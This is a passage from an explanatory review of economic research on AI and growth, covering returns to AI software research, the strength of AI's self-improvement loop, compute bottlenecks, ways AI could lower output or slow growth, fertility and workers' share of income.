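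The estimates for software are much higher. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026) collects several and adds a new one, based mainly on the falling cost of running AI models. The last column below is calculated with the singularity formula, assuming that efficiency initially triples every year, AI already does all the research, none of it is duplicated, and nothing else is scarce.

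| Evidence | Return | Range | Years to a singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | never |
| Tadepalli's estimate | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 14 |
| Computer vision, first estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 5.5 |
| Computer vision, second estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 4.4 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 1.9 |

Every range except the last includes 1. The evidence suggests that software research has better returns than research in general, but it can't show whether those returns are good enough.

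### How strong the loop is today

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress already sustains its own acceleration. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Doubling the computing power used in training has added about 4.5 points to the index. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds just as much, so each additional point takes roughly 15 percent more efficiency.

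"Could AI-driven growth lead to an empty planet?" puts the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research input have each tripled every year. Raising efficiency by 15 percent, enough for a model to score one point higher, therefore takes 15 percent more research. Each one-point gain must then raise research productivity by at least 15 percent to supply the research needed for the next point.

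To estimate the actual effect, Cunningham and colleagues compare two models from Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff have since estimated that AI makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point, which is below the threshold. Productivity would have had to rise about twelvefold to reach it.

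Even 9 percent is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and their labour is only one input to research. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, or 2 to 4 percent per point.

The threshold is uncertain too, because it depends on how fast algorithms have improved. If research input has tripled every year, the required gain per point is:

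| Yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency | Required productivity gain per point |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18% |
| 3-fold | 15% |
| 10-fold | 7% |

Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates for all three rates. At the highest rate, a 9 percent gain would be enough. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months. If research input is now growing more than threefold, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher.

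The productivity gains have also come unevenly. If the fourfold gain had come over the last 9 points rather than all 16, it would have met the 15 percent threshold. Cunningham and colleagues therefore conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but is getting stronger, and they do not rule out it crossing the threshold soon.

Crossing the threshold might speed up progress only briefly. AI could improve one part of model training very quickly while another stays the same, and the unimproved part would then determine the total cost. Some improvements also have low limits. If a program uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, better code can at most double its speed.

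### Enough researchers, and good enough ones

Standard growth models add up research effort as if quantity could always replace quality. Tadepalli, a researcher at GovAI, objects that by this logic enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, how much research it does on those tasks per unit of computing power.

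Efficiency and capability both have to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, a huge number of AIs can do research, but progress is still limited by how fast people finish the remaining tasks. If only capability improves, AI can do more tasks, but the same chips are shared among them, so each task gets less computing power.

Capability progress accelerates only if g_C, the rate at which automation raises effective research when machines are abundant, exceeds the growth in research input that kept progress steady in the past. Staff at the leading AI companies have grown about 2.4-fold a year. To replace that growth, machines would have to take over more than 28 percent of the remaining human tasks every year with Tadepalli's elasticity of 0.61, or 45 percent with Jones and Tonetti's 0.3.

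No one has a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates how fast they are being automated from METR's time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes in half its attempts. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli uses the time people take on METR's 96 test tasks to calculate that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the remaining human work. Better software accounts for 46 percent of the trend and more computing power for the rest. If the number of chips stayed fixed, software progress alone would therefore automate about 69 percent of the remaining tasks each year.

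That is well above either threshold, but the test tasks may be shorter than real research projects. At the pessimistic end of Tadepalli's range for task lengths, the pace falls to 37 percent a year, which is above the threshold for an elasticity of 0.61 but below the one for 0.3.

The efficiency condition is met more narrowly, with a return of 1.07. Lowering that return by about 6 percent would prevent an explosion in the central case. Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of plausible inputs, and both conditions held in 49 percent of them. Tadepalli stresses that this figure is not the probability of an explosion, because the inputs are noisy and come from different periods. Efficiency was the weaker condition in 80 percent of the draws, and the rate of efficiency progress accounted for 45 percent of the uncertainty.

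Tadepalli's result is compatible with the finding that today's loop is too weak. Cunningham and colleagues measure how much a better model speeds up research now, while people still do much of it. Tadepalli asks where present trends lead once machines do most of the tasks. The six-year simulation assumes that software research is already fully automated.

### Are chips for experiments the bottleneck?

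AI researchers need computing power to test ideas as well as to think of them. In 2024, OpenAI used only about 10 percent of its research computing for the final training of its products and most of the rest for experiments, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If AI multiplied the number of researchers by 100, they would have to share the same chips. If thinking and experiments were equally important, research would rise tenfold with an elasticity of substitution between them of 1, but would not quite double with an elasticity of 0.5.

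Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this elasticity from how AI companies' use of researchers and computing power responded to relative prices. Their results range from fixed proportions to easy substitution, so the elasticity remains very uncertain. Tadepalli's model leaves out experiments, so the 49 percent figure applies only if experiments are not a bottleneck.

Much of the dispute is about how large an experiment must be to be useful. If researchers can test an idea on a small model, better algorithms reduce the compute each test needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more and more tests. But if researchers can trust an idea only after testing it at full scale, each test needs more compute as the largest models grow.

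Past progress gives a reason for pessimism. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older AI designs with and without particular innovations. The researchers accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but all except a factor of about 2.6 came from changes that help more as models get larger. Progress that doesn't depend on scale averaged only about 9 percent a year. At that rate, the return to software research would be around 0.1, and an explosion with a fixed number of chips would be impossible.

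Another possible explanation, which Cunningham and colleagues point out, is that researchers looked for algorithms that suit large models because they expected to have more chips every year. If the supply stopped growing, they might look for different ones. We can't tell from history what they would find, since computing power has never stopped growing. A better test would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. AI agents could make this test cheaper by doing the work of the extra staff.

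Even a severe bottleneck would not stop progress while the supply of chips keeps growing. The world's AI computing capacity is doubling every seven months, according to a recent estimate. Under such a bottleneck, AI progress would depend on how fast companies can build chips, power stations and data centres. Local opposition can slow construction, and in the United States it led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

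### How much research agents already do

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the most direct figures on automation inside an AI company. In October, agents completed an estimated 46 percent of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The failure rate fell from 77 to 54 percent in seven months, equivalent to a 46 percent decline per year.

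That rate is a rough check on Tadepalli's estimate. If better software again accounts for 46 percent of the improvement, the rate with a fixed number of chips is about 24 percent a year. This is slightly below the required 28 percent and far below the 69 percent that Tadepalli infers from METR's tests. The comparison is crude because researchers may have changed which tasks they choose to hand over. Still, it suggests that capability could be a tighter constraint in real laboratories than in benchmarks.

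The agents' abilities are also uneven. They succeeded in 79 percent of attempts to check on training runs but failed in 75 percent of tasks that involved writing code for running models, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). On longer tasks (four to eight hours), more than half of the successes still required a person to step in, according to the newsletter The Rundown AI.

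The Rundown AI also notes that OpenAI's success rates leave out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August, but the researchers also had more computing power, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from agents. Agents can also be expensive, with some researchers using up to $23,000 worth a day, according to Udinmwen.

The speed of research also depends on more than the completion rate. Benjamin Jones (2025) shows that the effect of AI on a field depends on the share of tasks it performs, its productivity at those tasks and the strength of the bottlenecks. If agents did 46 percent of all research tasks at no cost, research would speed up by a factor of 3.4 at an elasticity of 0.5. OpenAI's figure covers only tasks of a certain length that researchers chose to delegate, so the actual gain could be much smaller.

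Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, found that the best models met about 65 percent of the grading criteria on average. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported a later round with newer models, in which none of the six models tested reached the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Work that meets two thirds of the criteria can save time, but a person has to find and fix the rest until models can do that themselves.

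There is some evidence that AI is getting better at judging what to try next, which might seem the hardest part of research to automate. Anthropic compared its models' decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. The models released in 2025 did better than the researchers half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time in April 2026.

### From better AI to higher GDP

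AI could become much better at improving AI without becoming equally useful elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which raise economic output. Only the narrow ones are necessary for the research loop. They expect progress to speed up first in work that computers can check, such as programming and mathematics, because a model can then try many answers and learn from the correct ones.

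Mathematics shows how far AI can go under those conditions. In 2026, OpenAI published solutions to long-standing open problems in geometry, cryptography and complexity theory. Performance still varies between fields that allow a lot of checking. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives the OpenAI model a record score of 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering, where a rival scores higher. The solutions are strong evidence that AI can make original discoveries, but weaker evidence about the rest of research, because a proof requires no laboratory, clinical trial or large training run.

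For AI progress to accelerate through the whole economy, better models would also have to raise GDP enough to pay for many more chips. By Cunningham and colleagues' numbers, the AI research loop has at most 0.56 of the strength it needs, so the economic loop would have to supply at least 0.44. By their formula, leaving aside the value of new data, each point on the capabilities index would then have to raise GDP by more than 3 percent. At that rate, the 16 points gained since February 2025 would have made the economy over 50 percent larger, but it has grown far less.

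The economic loop is much stronger within the AI industry. Companies' revenue has roughly tripled every year, and investors add money because they expect more. This money can pay for rapid growth in computing power long before GDP accelerates, but only until AI spending becomes large relative to the whole economy.

The main assumptions that separate these models from Jones and Tonetti's are:

| | Jones and Tonetti | Models of AI research |
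|---|---|---|
| Remaining human tasks that machines take over each year | 1.7%, private business since 1950 | 69%, AI research (Tadepalli) |
| Return to research | about 0.3, all ideas | 0.8 to 1.9, software |
| Yearly progress at the start | 1.2%, TFP since 1950 | about threefold, algorithmic efficiency |
| Elasticity of substitution between tasks | 0.3 | 0.61 (Tadepalli) |
| What accelerates | income per person | AI capability |

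The elasticity matters far less than the pace of automation. With Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3, Tadepalli's return for capability falls from 3.45 to 1.9, which is still above 1, and the return for efficiency doesn't change. Jones and Tonetti's figure of 1.7 percent for the pace of automation covers everything that private businesses do, including building houses and cleaning hotel rooms, while Tadepalli's 69 percent comes from software and research tasks that people do at a computer.

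Both could therefore be right, with AI capability accelerating for years while GDP grows only a little faster. Under Jones and Tonetti's assumptions, even unlimited cognitive work gives GDP only a one-time gain. Growth could continue beyond that only if AI also sped up the automation of physical work, for instance by designing cheap and capable robots. This is possible in the network model, since better software can speed up research in every other sector. Nobody has yet measured how strong that effect would be outside software and chips.

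## How AI itself could slow or reverse growth

In the Empty Planet and weak-link models, AI at worst does too little to keep growth going. Some economists have asked whether better AI could instead make an economy grow more slowly, or produce less, than it would have otherwise.

### Inventions that become obsolete too soon

A company pays for research because a successful invention earns monopoly profits until a better one replaces it. Economists call this replacement creative destruction. It drives growth, but a company that expects a rival to overtake it within months has little reason to invent.

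In an appendix to their chapter, Aghion and colleagues split innovation into two steps. A new general-purpose technology, such as the electric motor or the computer, has to appear first. Human researchers then invent a product that uses it. AI speeds up only the arrival of the technology. Growth depends on the average length of the whole cycle in years:

growth = ln γ ÷ (wait for the technology + wait for the product)

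where γ (gamma) is the factor by which each new product raises productivity. Aghion and colleagues conclude that as the wait for the technology shrinks to zero, creative destruction becomes so fast that people stop doing research. The wait for the product then becomes endless, and growth fades away.

The paper's equations don't support this conclusion. In the model, a new technology doesn't hurt the existing producer until somebody invents a product that uses it, and only people can invent such products. If people stopped inventing, no monopoly would end, so the next inventor could expect to keep the profits forever and research would be profitable again. Human research therefore falls, but not to zero.

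To illustrate their equations, suppose each product raises productivity by 20 percent, firms charge 25 percent above cost, and the interest rate is 5 percent. If the whole workforce did research, inventing the next product would take two years on average.

| Average wait for a new technology | Workers in research while a technology awaits its product | Average wait for the product | Growth per year |
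|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 54% | 3.7 years | 1.3% |
| 5 years | 29% | 6.9 years | 1.5% |
| 2 years | 20% | 10 years | 1.5% |
| None | 15% | 13 years | 1.4% |

Faster machines do eventually lower growth here, but only by about a tenth of a percentage point.

The danger is greater if AI lets rivals copy products, a possibility that Aghion and colleagues raise separately. Copying a product ends its maker's monopoly without any human research. With the numbers above, nobody would pay for research if rivals could copy the average product in less than ten years. Stronger patents would restore the incentive to do research, and governments could fund research that firms no longer find profitable.

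Aghion and colleagues point out two other ways the result could fail. If machines also invented the products, growth could explode as before. And if faster AI cost money, firms would stop paying for it once no human researchers were left to use its discoveries, unless AI became almost free.

### When automation cuts saving

Automation could also shrink an economy by reducing the wages from which people save. *Robots Are Us*, a paper by Seth Benzell and several co-authors, models this effect. The economist Alex Imas (2026) reviews it in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* People in the model live for two periods, working and saving when young and living off their savings when old. Nobody leaves an inheritance, so the savings of the young are the only source of the next generation's capital.

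Suppose an economy produces 100 and pays 60 in wages. The young save a fifth of their wages, or 12, and machines wear out within a generation. Automation then raises output to 110 but cuts wages to 40. Saving falls to 8, so the next generation has a third less capital. If capital has an exponent of one third in the production function, output drops to 96. Wages and saving then fall further, and output eventually settles at about 90.

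In *Robots Are Us*, automation comes from software that lasts. Programmers at first earn more because their code stays useful for longer, but the old code accumulates and reduces demand for new programming. Once a chess program beats every human player, for example, few people will pay for a better one. When Benzell and colleagues raise the share of code that survives each period from zero to 70 percent, national income first rises 7.8 percent and then falls to 4.2 percent below its starting point. The capital stock shrinks by 65 percent and wages fall by 25 percent.

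In that simulation, the young save 20 percent, but with a saving rate of 85 percent, the same technology makes people permanently better off. In the smaller example, output would stay at 110 if the young saved 30 percent of their wages instead of 20, or if a public fund invested 4 of the 70 that goes to owners.

The weakest assumption is that owners of capital save nothing. Many rich people save a large part of their income and leave it to their children. If families cared about their descendants as much as about themselves, they would save more when scarce capital raised the interest rate. Each period of the model lasts 30 to 40 years, which gives governments and pension funds time to notice that capital is shrinking.

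### When owners have all they want

The demand-collapse argument instead assumes that owners save too much. Imas illustrates it with an island of 100 workers and 10 owners. Each owner wants at most 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day. When machines take over fishing and harvesting, the workers lose their wages and stop buying. The machines could produce 10,000 units a day, but the owners want only 200.

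In Imas's model, firms produce only what people will buy. People spend a fixed amount whatever they earn, called baseline consumption, plus a share of their income. Output is then

output = baseline consumption ÷ (1 − average share of income spent)

AI could reduce output by shifting income from workers to owners, who spend a smaller share of it. Suppose workers spend 90 percent of their income and owners spend 20 percent. If workers receive 60 percent of all income, people spend 62 percent of income on average. Adding 38 units of spending that does not depend on income gives an output of 100. If AI cuts the workers' share of income to 5 percent, average spending falls to 23.5 percent of income. Output then falls to about 52, even if lower prices raise the spending that does not depend on income to 40.

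Cheaper goods would have to double baseline consumption to keep output at 100. Imas thinks people would want many new things, as they came to want air conditioning and foreign travel, and concludes that AI probably won't shrink the economy. A gradual loss of wages would also give governments time to respond.

The larger problem is that the money owners don't spend disappears in the simple model, whereas in a real economy much of it pays for investment. Imas therefore adds investment, which initially takes 15 percent of output. After automation, it would have to absorb more than half of output to prevent a slump. Interest rates might not be able to fall far enough to make that much investment worthwhile, in which case output drops to about 37.

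But most models of advanced AI predict high returns on investment. In the simulation by Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye described earlier, for example, Transformative AI makes capital scarcer and more profitable. A lasting slump requires machines that can replace nearly all workers, yet owners who see no profit in building more of them. That could happen if owners had everything they wanted, but not while they would pay for more computing power, medical research or space travel.

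Imas's preferred remedy is a sovereign wealth fund, a publicly owned investment fund that pays dividends to every citizen. It could help with both problems because it could raise spending and save. He would forbid people to sell their stakes, because some would otherwise end up with neither wages nor capital. In the simple example with a baseline of 40, output stays at 100 only if people who spend like workers receive 57 percent of all income. If wages supplied only 5 percent, the fund would have to pay out about half of national income, far more than any existing fund does. It could pay out less if investment absorbed some of the owners' savings.

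### Safer research questions

Firms choose what to research as well as how much, and faster replacement by rivals may make them more cautious. *Bridging Distant Ideas* models every innovation as a combination of two existing ideas. Combining very different ideas succeeds less often but brings larger gains. It also opens new fields in which rivals can make the next discovery.

Suppose a modest invention earns 10 a year and an ambitious one earns 15, but ambitious projects succeed only 80 percent as often. Rivals replace 2 percent of modest inventions a year and 3 percent of ambitious ones, because ambitious inventions open more opportunities. At an interest rate of 5 percent, the modest project is worth 10 ÷ 0.07, or 143, and the ambitious one 0.8 × 15 ÷ 0.08, or 150. If AI raises the relative success rate of ambitious projects to 90 percent but also makes rivals replace all inventions ten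 times as fast, the modest project is worth 40 and the ambitious one 39. The firm then chooses the modest project, even though AI has made the ambitious one easier.

In the paper's main simulation, automation leads firms to try more ambitious combinations until machines do about 80 percent of research tasks. Firms then become more cautious, but growth keeps rising because discoveries come more often. With another set of parameters, firms become more cautious once machines do more than 25 percent of research tasks, and further automation slows growth once they do more than about 70 percent. The parameters are illustrative, so these percentages are not forecasts. If ambitious inventions did not open more opportunities for rivals, automation would always make firms more ambitious.

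The simulations suggest that longer-lasting protection for inventors would encourage bolder research. The paper finds that firms are more cautious than is best for society whenever a typical innovation raises knowledge by less than 172 percent, and nearly all innovations surely fall below that threshold. Firms worry that rivals will build on their work, but those later discoveries benefit everyone else.

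*Bridging Distant Ideas* summarises two models by the economist Joshua Gans that predict the opposite pattern. Modest AI favours routine work in familiar fields, and only very capable AI leads scientists to explore. Theory alone therefore can't show whether AI will narrow research.

### Does AI narrow science?

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu et al., 2024) is the largest study of whether AI narrows scientific research, covering 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. The study used a language model to place each paper on a map, with similar papers close together. Papers that used AI covered 4.63 percent less of the map than equal-sized samples of other papers. Scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as those who didn't, but papers that cited the same AI work cited one another 22 percent less often than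 papers that cited the same non-AI work. Hao and colleagues attribute the narrowing mainly to AI being most useful where researchers have already collected a lot of data.

This does not show that science as a whole has narrowed. Only 0.75 percent of the papers used AI, and if scientists write these papers in addition to their other work, the range of topics can't shrink. Most of the data also predate today's language models, and Hao and colleagues say they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

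*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) finds that papers using AI are 16 percentage points more likely to rank in the top tenth for unusual combinations of knowledge, but only 5 points more likely to introduce new terms. AI may therefore help scientists combine existing ideas more than it helps them find new subjects. However, applying machine learning to an old problem may count as an unusual combination.

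Google DeepMind's 2021 release of AlphaFold2, which predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins, gives better evidence because the change was sudden. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) compares proteins whose structure was unknown before the release with those whose structure was already known. Basic research on the first group rose by 15 to 40 percent relative to the second, although early drug development has not followed. *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) also presents AlphaFold2 as evidence against the fear that AI narrows scientific research.

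Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, reach a different conclusion about the release of AlphaFold2. For proteins with complete and usable predictions, laboratory experiments to determine structures rose by 41 percent, and follow-up experiments on proteins that scientists had already studied rose by 64 percent. Experimenters moved towards familiar proteins, while scientists who use the structures in other research moved towards unfamiliar ones. Both conclusions can be true, since AlphaFold2 may have broadened biology even if it made experimental work on protein structures more conservative.

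Language models may affect fields more uniformly, because researchers in every field use them to write. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (2026) measured how much research proposals to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and National Science Foundation (NSF) differed from recently funded work. According to Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals*, NIH proposals that involved language models were more likely to win funding. Kellogg Insight's *AI Could Help Researchers Get Funding* reports that heavy use was associated with about 5 percent more publications, but rarely with highly cited ones. The NSF proposals showed neither advantage. These are correlations, and applicants with safer ideas may use AI more.

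Duplicated research lowers λ, the exponent on research input in the idea production function. If AI raised research input tenfold, researchers would produce 5.6 times as many ideas a year with a λ of 3/4, but only 3.2 times as many with a λ of 1/2. More duplication would reduce the gain, but research would still speed up.

### Who trains the next experts

AI could do more lasting damage if people learn less. In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, Ide (2025) models skills that beginners can learn only by working beside an expert. Experts take on beginners because they need help with routine tasks. When machines do those tasks, output rises at once, but the best experts need fewer beginners.

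Suppose the best experts have a skill level of 2, other experts have a skill level of 1, and beginners end up as skilled as whoever trains them. If the best experts train 40 percent of beginners, the next generation's average skill level is 1.4. If automation cuts that share to 20 percent, the average is 1.2, even though just as many beginners have jobs. In Ide's full model, the spread of the best skills drives growth, so training fewer beginners under the best experts slows growth.

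The effect reverses if AI lets top experts run so many more projects that they take on more beginners in total. Beginners might also borrow against their future earnings to pay for good training, but banks rarely make such loans because they can't repossess skills. A subsidy for training posts could make up for the missing loans.

Early studies that Ide cites find weaker employment for junior workers in occupations exposed to AI. No one has yet followed those workers to see whether they learn less. In science, Hao and colleagues found that teams using AI had 31 percent fewer junior members, but junior scientists who used AI led their first project 1.4 years sooner. They may have learned faster, or the most promising ones may have been quicker to adopt AI.

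*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) studies how AI could erode shared knowledge. A doctor who works out a difficult case learns about the patient and a little about the disease, which colleagues can use. If AI gives accurate advice about the patient, the doctor has less reason to do this work, and without it colleagues learn nothing from the case. As shared knowledge shrinks, learning becomes less rewarding, so people put even less effort into it. If they cut their effort sharply enough in response to good advice, shared knowledge eventually vanishes.

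Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar's model implies that society may be better off with less accurate AI advice, and that better ways to pool what people learn always help. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) objects that nobody has measured how strongly people's effort responds to AI, and that AI can produce general knowledge itself. AI's recent proofs in mathematics support the second objection. When Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar let AI generate some knowledge without people, shared knowledge no longer vanishes in their model, but it can still fall to a low level.

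There is evidence that people have become less active on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, and in the parts of Wikipedia that ChatGPT can best replace. This supports the first step of the argument, but it doesn't show that programmers know less, because they may be learning from AI what they used to learn from each other.

### Lower output or slower growth

A lower level of output is a one-time loss, whereas slower growth makes the loss larger every year. The mechanisms differ in which of these they cause:

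| Mechanism | What it lowers | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Faster replacement or copying of inventions | Growth, and severely only if copying is fast | Theory only |
| Lower saving out of wages | Level of output | Simulations |
| Too little spending by owners | Level of output | Rich people spend less of their income, but AI investment is growing fast |
| More cautious research | Growth | Mixed |
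| Fewer beginners with the best experts | Growth | Fewer junior posts, but no data on skills |
| Less learning that others can use | Level of shared knowledge | Less activity on public sites |

The evidence is strongest for changes in how people do research and start their careers, but it does not yet show any effect on growth. No single mechanism makes stagnation look likely by itself. The effects on research and training matter most while people still do essential parts of the work. If machines did all of it, growth would no longer depend on human skills, but a shortage of saving or spending would become more likely because fewer people would earn wages.

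## Births, work and human survival when growth no longer needs people

If machines do all production and research, output could keep rising while the population shrank to a million or even to zero. But the population wouldn't necessarily shrink, because people have children for reasons other than economic growth and can earn wages from work that growth no longer depends on. Extinction would require a catastrophe or many centuries of low birth rates. Whether AI lowers births, whether it ends paid work and whether it kills everyone are therefore separate questions.

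### What automation does to births

AI could lower birth rates by making work less secure, since couples may postpone children when they fear for their jobs. It could also increase the pay parents give up to care for children. If AI doubles a lawyer's hourly pay, a year at home with a baby costs twice as much in lost earnings. AI companions might replace some relationships that would have led to children, though this is speculative. But machines could make childcare and housework cheaper, and higher incomes could help families afford the children they want.

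In the best-known cross-country study of population and automation, *Automation and population growth*, Abeliansky and Prettner (2023) followed 60 countries from 1993 to 2013. They found that a 1 percent increase in population growth was associated with about 2 percent slower growth in robot density, the number of robots relative to workers. Some of this association may be arithmetic, because slower growth in the number of workers raises robot density even if firms buy no extra robots. The result supports the idea that countries with few births automate faster, but it can't show whether automation reduces births.

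Massimo Anelli, Osea Giuntella and Luca Stella compared American regions and found that where firms installed more robots, births within marriage fell and births outside it rose, with no clear change in the total. They think robots hurt men's earnings relative to women's and made men less attractive as husbands. Anna Matysiak, Daniela Bellani and Honorata Bogusz (2023) studied regions in six European countries and found that robots appeared to lower fertility in heavily industrial regions and those with less-educated populations, while it may have risen in better-educated and richer regions.

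These studies cover industrial robots, which mostly replaced factory workers. AI may affect educated office workers sooner, and a Finnish study suggests that this could have a larger effect on births. Kristiina Huttunen and Jenni Kellokumpu followed couples after one partner lost a job in a plant closure or mass layoff. For every 100 women who lost their jobs, about three fewer children were born, mainly because highly educated women had fewer. Men's job losses reduced family income more but had no significant effect on the number of children.

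### Housework, dividends and longer lives

Rachael Ngai argued at the GovAI webinar that births fell partly because work moved out of the home. On a family farm, children could help and a mother could combine farm work with looking after them. Once families moved to cities, a woman usually had to leave home to earn money. Worldwide, women still spend about three times as many hours as men on housework and childcare, which may make a young woman hesitate to marry or have children. Ngai doubted that childcare subsidies and maternity leave would be enough, so she looked to paid help with housework and to changing expectations of mothers.

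Hiring help is cheap only for people who earn much more than the helper. If all wages double, a nanny costs twice as much too, so growth alone doesn't make human childcare more affordable, but a machine that did the work would make childcare more affordable. If a woman spends three hours a day on housework and a man one, and machines halve the work without changing how they divide it, she saves an hour and a half and he saves half an hour.

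Machines that save work at home may not raise births. Martha Bailey and William Collins found in 2011 that during the baby boom of the 1940s and 1950s, births rose less in American counties where electricity and appliances spread faster, although some economists have credited washing machines and other appliances with the boom. The Amish, who strictly limit such technology, had a baby boom as well. Childcare robots might still have a larger effect than washing machines, because looking after a child takes more of a parent's time than laundry does.

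The effect of higher income on births depends on where the income comes from. Suppose a couple earns $60,000 a year, and having another child would cost them $15,000 in lost pay, or 25 percent of their income. If their wages double, the lost pay doubles too and is still 25 percent of their income. If they instead receive a $60,000 dividend from an economy run by machines, the lost pay stays at $15,000, which is now 12.5 percent of their income. In Jones's fertility model, all income comes from work, so growth leaves births unchanged. If the model included a large dividend, families would spend more time on children.

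The evidence that extra money leads people to have more children is mixed. David Cesarini and colleagues studied Swedish lottery players and found that men who won large sums had more children, while women's winnings had no detectable effect on births. Lottery winners become richer than their neighbours, which may help a man find a partner. A dividend paid to everyone would not give him that advantage, and it might push up the price of family homes.

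Longer lives would delay population decline even if women had no more children than they do now. If births fell by 1 percent a year and people lived 170 years instead of 85, the population would eventually be a little over three times as large as it would otherwise have been at the same date. It would again be shrinking by 1 percent a year, but it would reach any given size about 120 years later. If nobody died, the population would rise by roughly three quarters and then level off, because each generation would still be smaller than the last. The population could keep growing only if people went on having children during their longer lives.

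Nobody can yet say whether AI will raise or lower births overall. Past automation seems to have changed who had children more than how many they had. AI's effect may depend largely on whether families without good jobs receive income from other sources.

### A few tasks and most of the income

At NASA, "computer" was once a job title. Women with that title did the calculations for spaceflight by hand, as Benjamin Jones reminded the webinar, until machines took over the whole occupation. Machines have taken over many other tasks since then, yet workers' share of national income has fallen only modestly. Jones and Tonetti use these figures for American private business:

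| | 1950 | 1975 | 2000 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks done by machines | 33% | 55% | 72% | 81% |
| Capital's share of income | 35% | 33% | 33% | 42% |

Workers did 19 percent of the tasks in 2023 but received 58 percent of the income. If every task always received the same share of spending, as in Zeira's original model of automation, capital's share of income would have risen to 81 percent. The task shares are the rough ChatGPT estimates described earlier, but the gap is large enough that it would remain even if they were quite inaccurate.

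A small example shows why this happens and when it stops. Suppose 100 workers divide their time between two equally important tasks with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. Output is 100, and all of it goes to wages. Then machines arrive, each able to do as much as one worker. The table compares machines that can do only one of the tasks with machines that can do both:

| Number of machines | Output, one task | Total wages, one task | Output, both tasks | Total wages, both tasks |
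|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 364 | 331 | 1,100 | 100 |
| Unlimited | 400 | 400 | unlimited | 100 |

When machines can do only one of the two tasks, all the workers end up doing the other. With 100 machines, labour's share of income falls to half. But as machines multiply further, Baumol's cost disease shifts almost all spending to the human task, and labour's share rises back towards 100 percent. When machines can do both tasks, an extra worker is worth exactly as much as an extra machine, so wages stay at 100 however rich the economy becomes.

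The switch from one case to the other could be painful. With 1,000 machines, output triples and wages fall by 70 percent as soon as the machines can do the second task.

Charles Jones applies the same reasoning to particular jobs. In 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that medical schools should stop training radiologists, but there are more radiologists now, and they earn more. Reading scans is only part of the job, so a machine that reads them can make the rest of a radiologist's work more valuable. Jones expects Uber drivers to do worse, because AI may take over everything they do.

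In *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026), Benjamin Jones argues that falling prices and bottlenecks could make automation good for workers. But the example above suggests that wages don't rise until machines do much more work than people used to do, so machines that are barely better than workers bring disruption without much benefit.

However, a high labour share isn't always good news. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, labour's share goes to zero if machines eventually do every task, stays near 64 percent if people's share of tasks shrinks without disappearing, and rises to 100 percent if people always do 3 percent of tasks. In the last case, the economy ends up nearly stagnant, and workers receive nearly all income because their tasks limit growth.

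### When computing power sets the wage

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo works out what happens when machines can do all the work. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as knowing how to do every kind of valuable work with some finite amount of computing power. For physical work, he counts energy and machinery as part of the computing power. He also assumes that the supply of computing power grows without limit.

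Restrepo separates bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't have to. Producing energy, moving goods and advancing science are probably bottlenecks. Hospitality, crafts, design and, he suggests, academic economics may be supplementary. Machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, because leaving any of it to a fixed number of people would stop growth. People may keep some supplementary work, since the computing power needed to automate it is more useful elsewhere.

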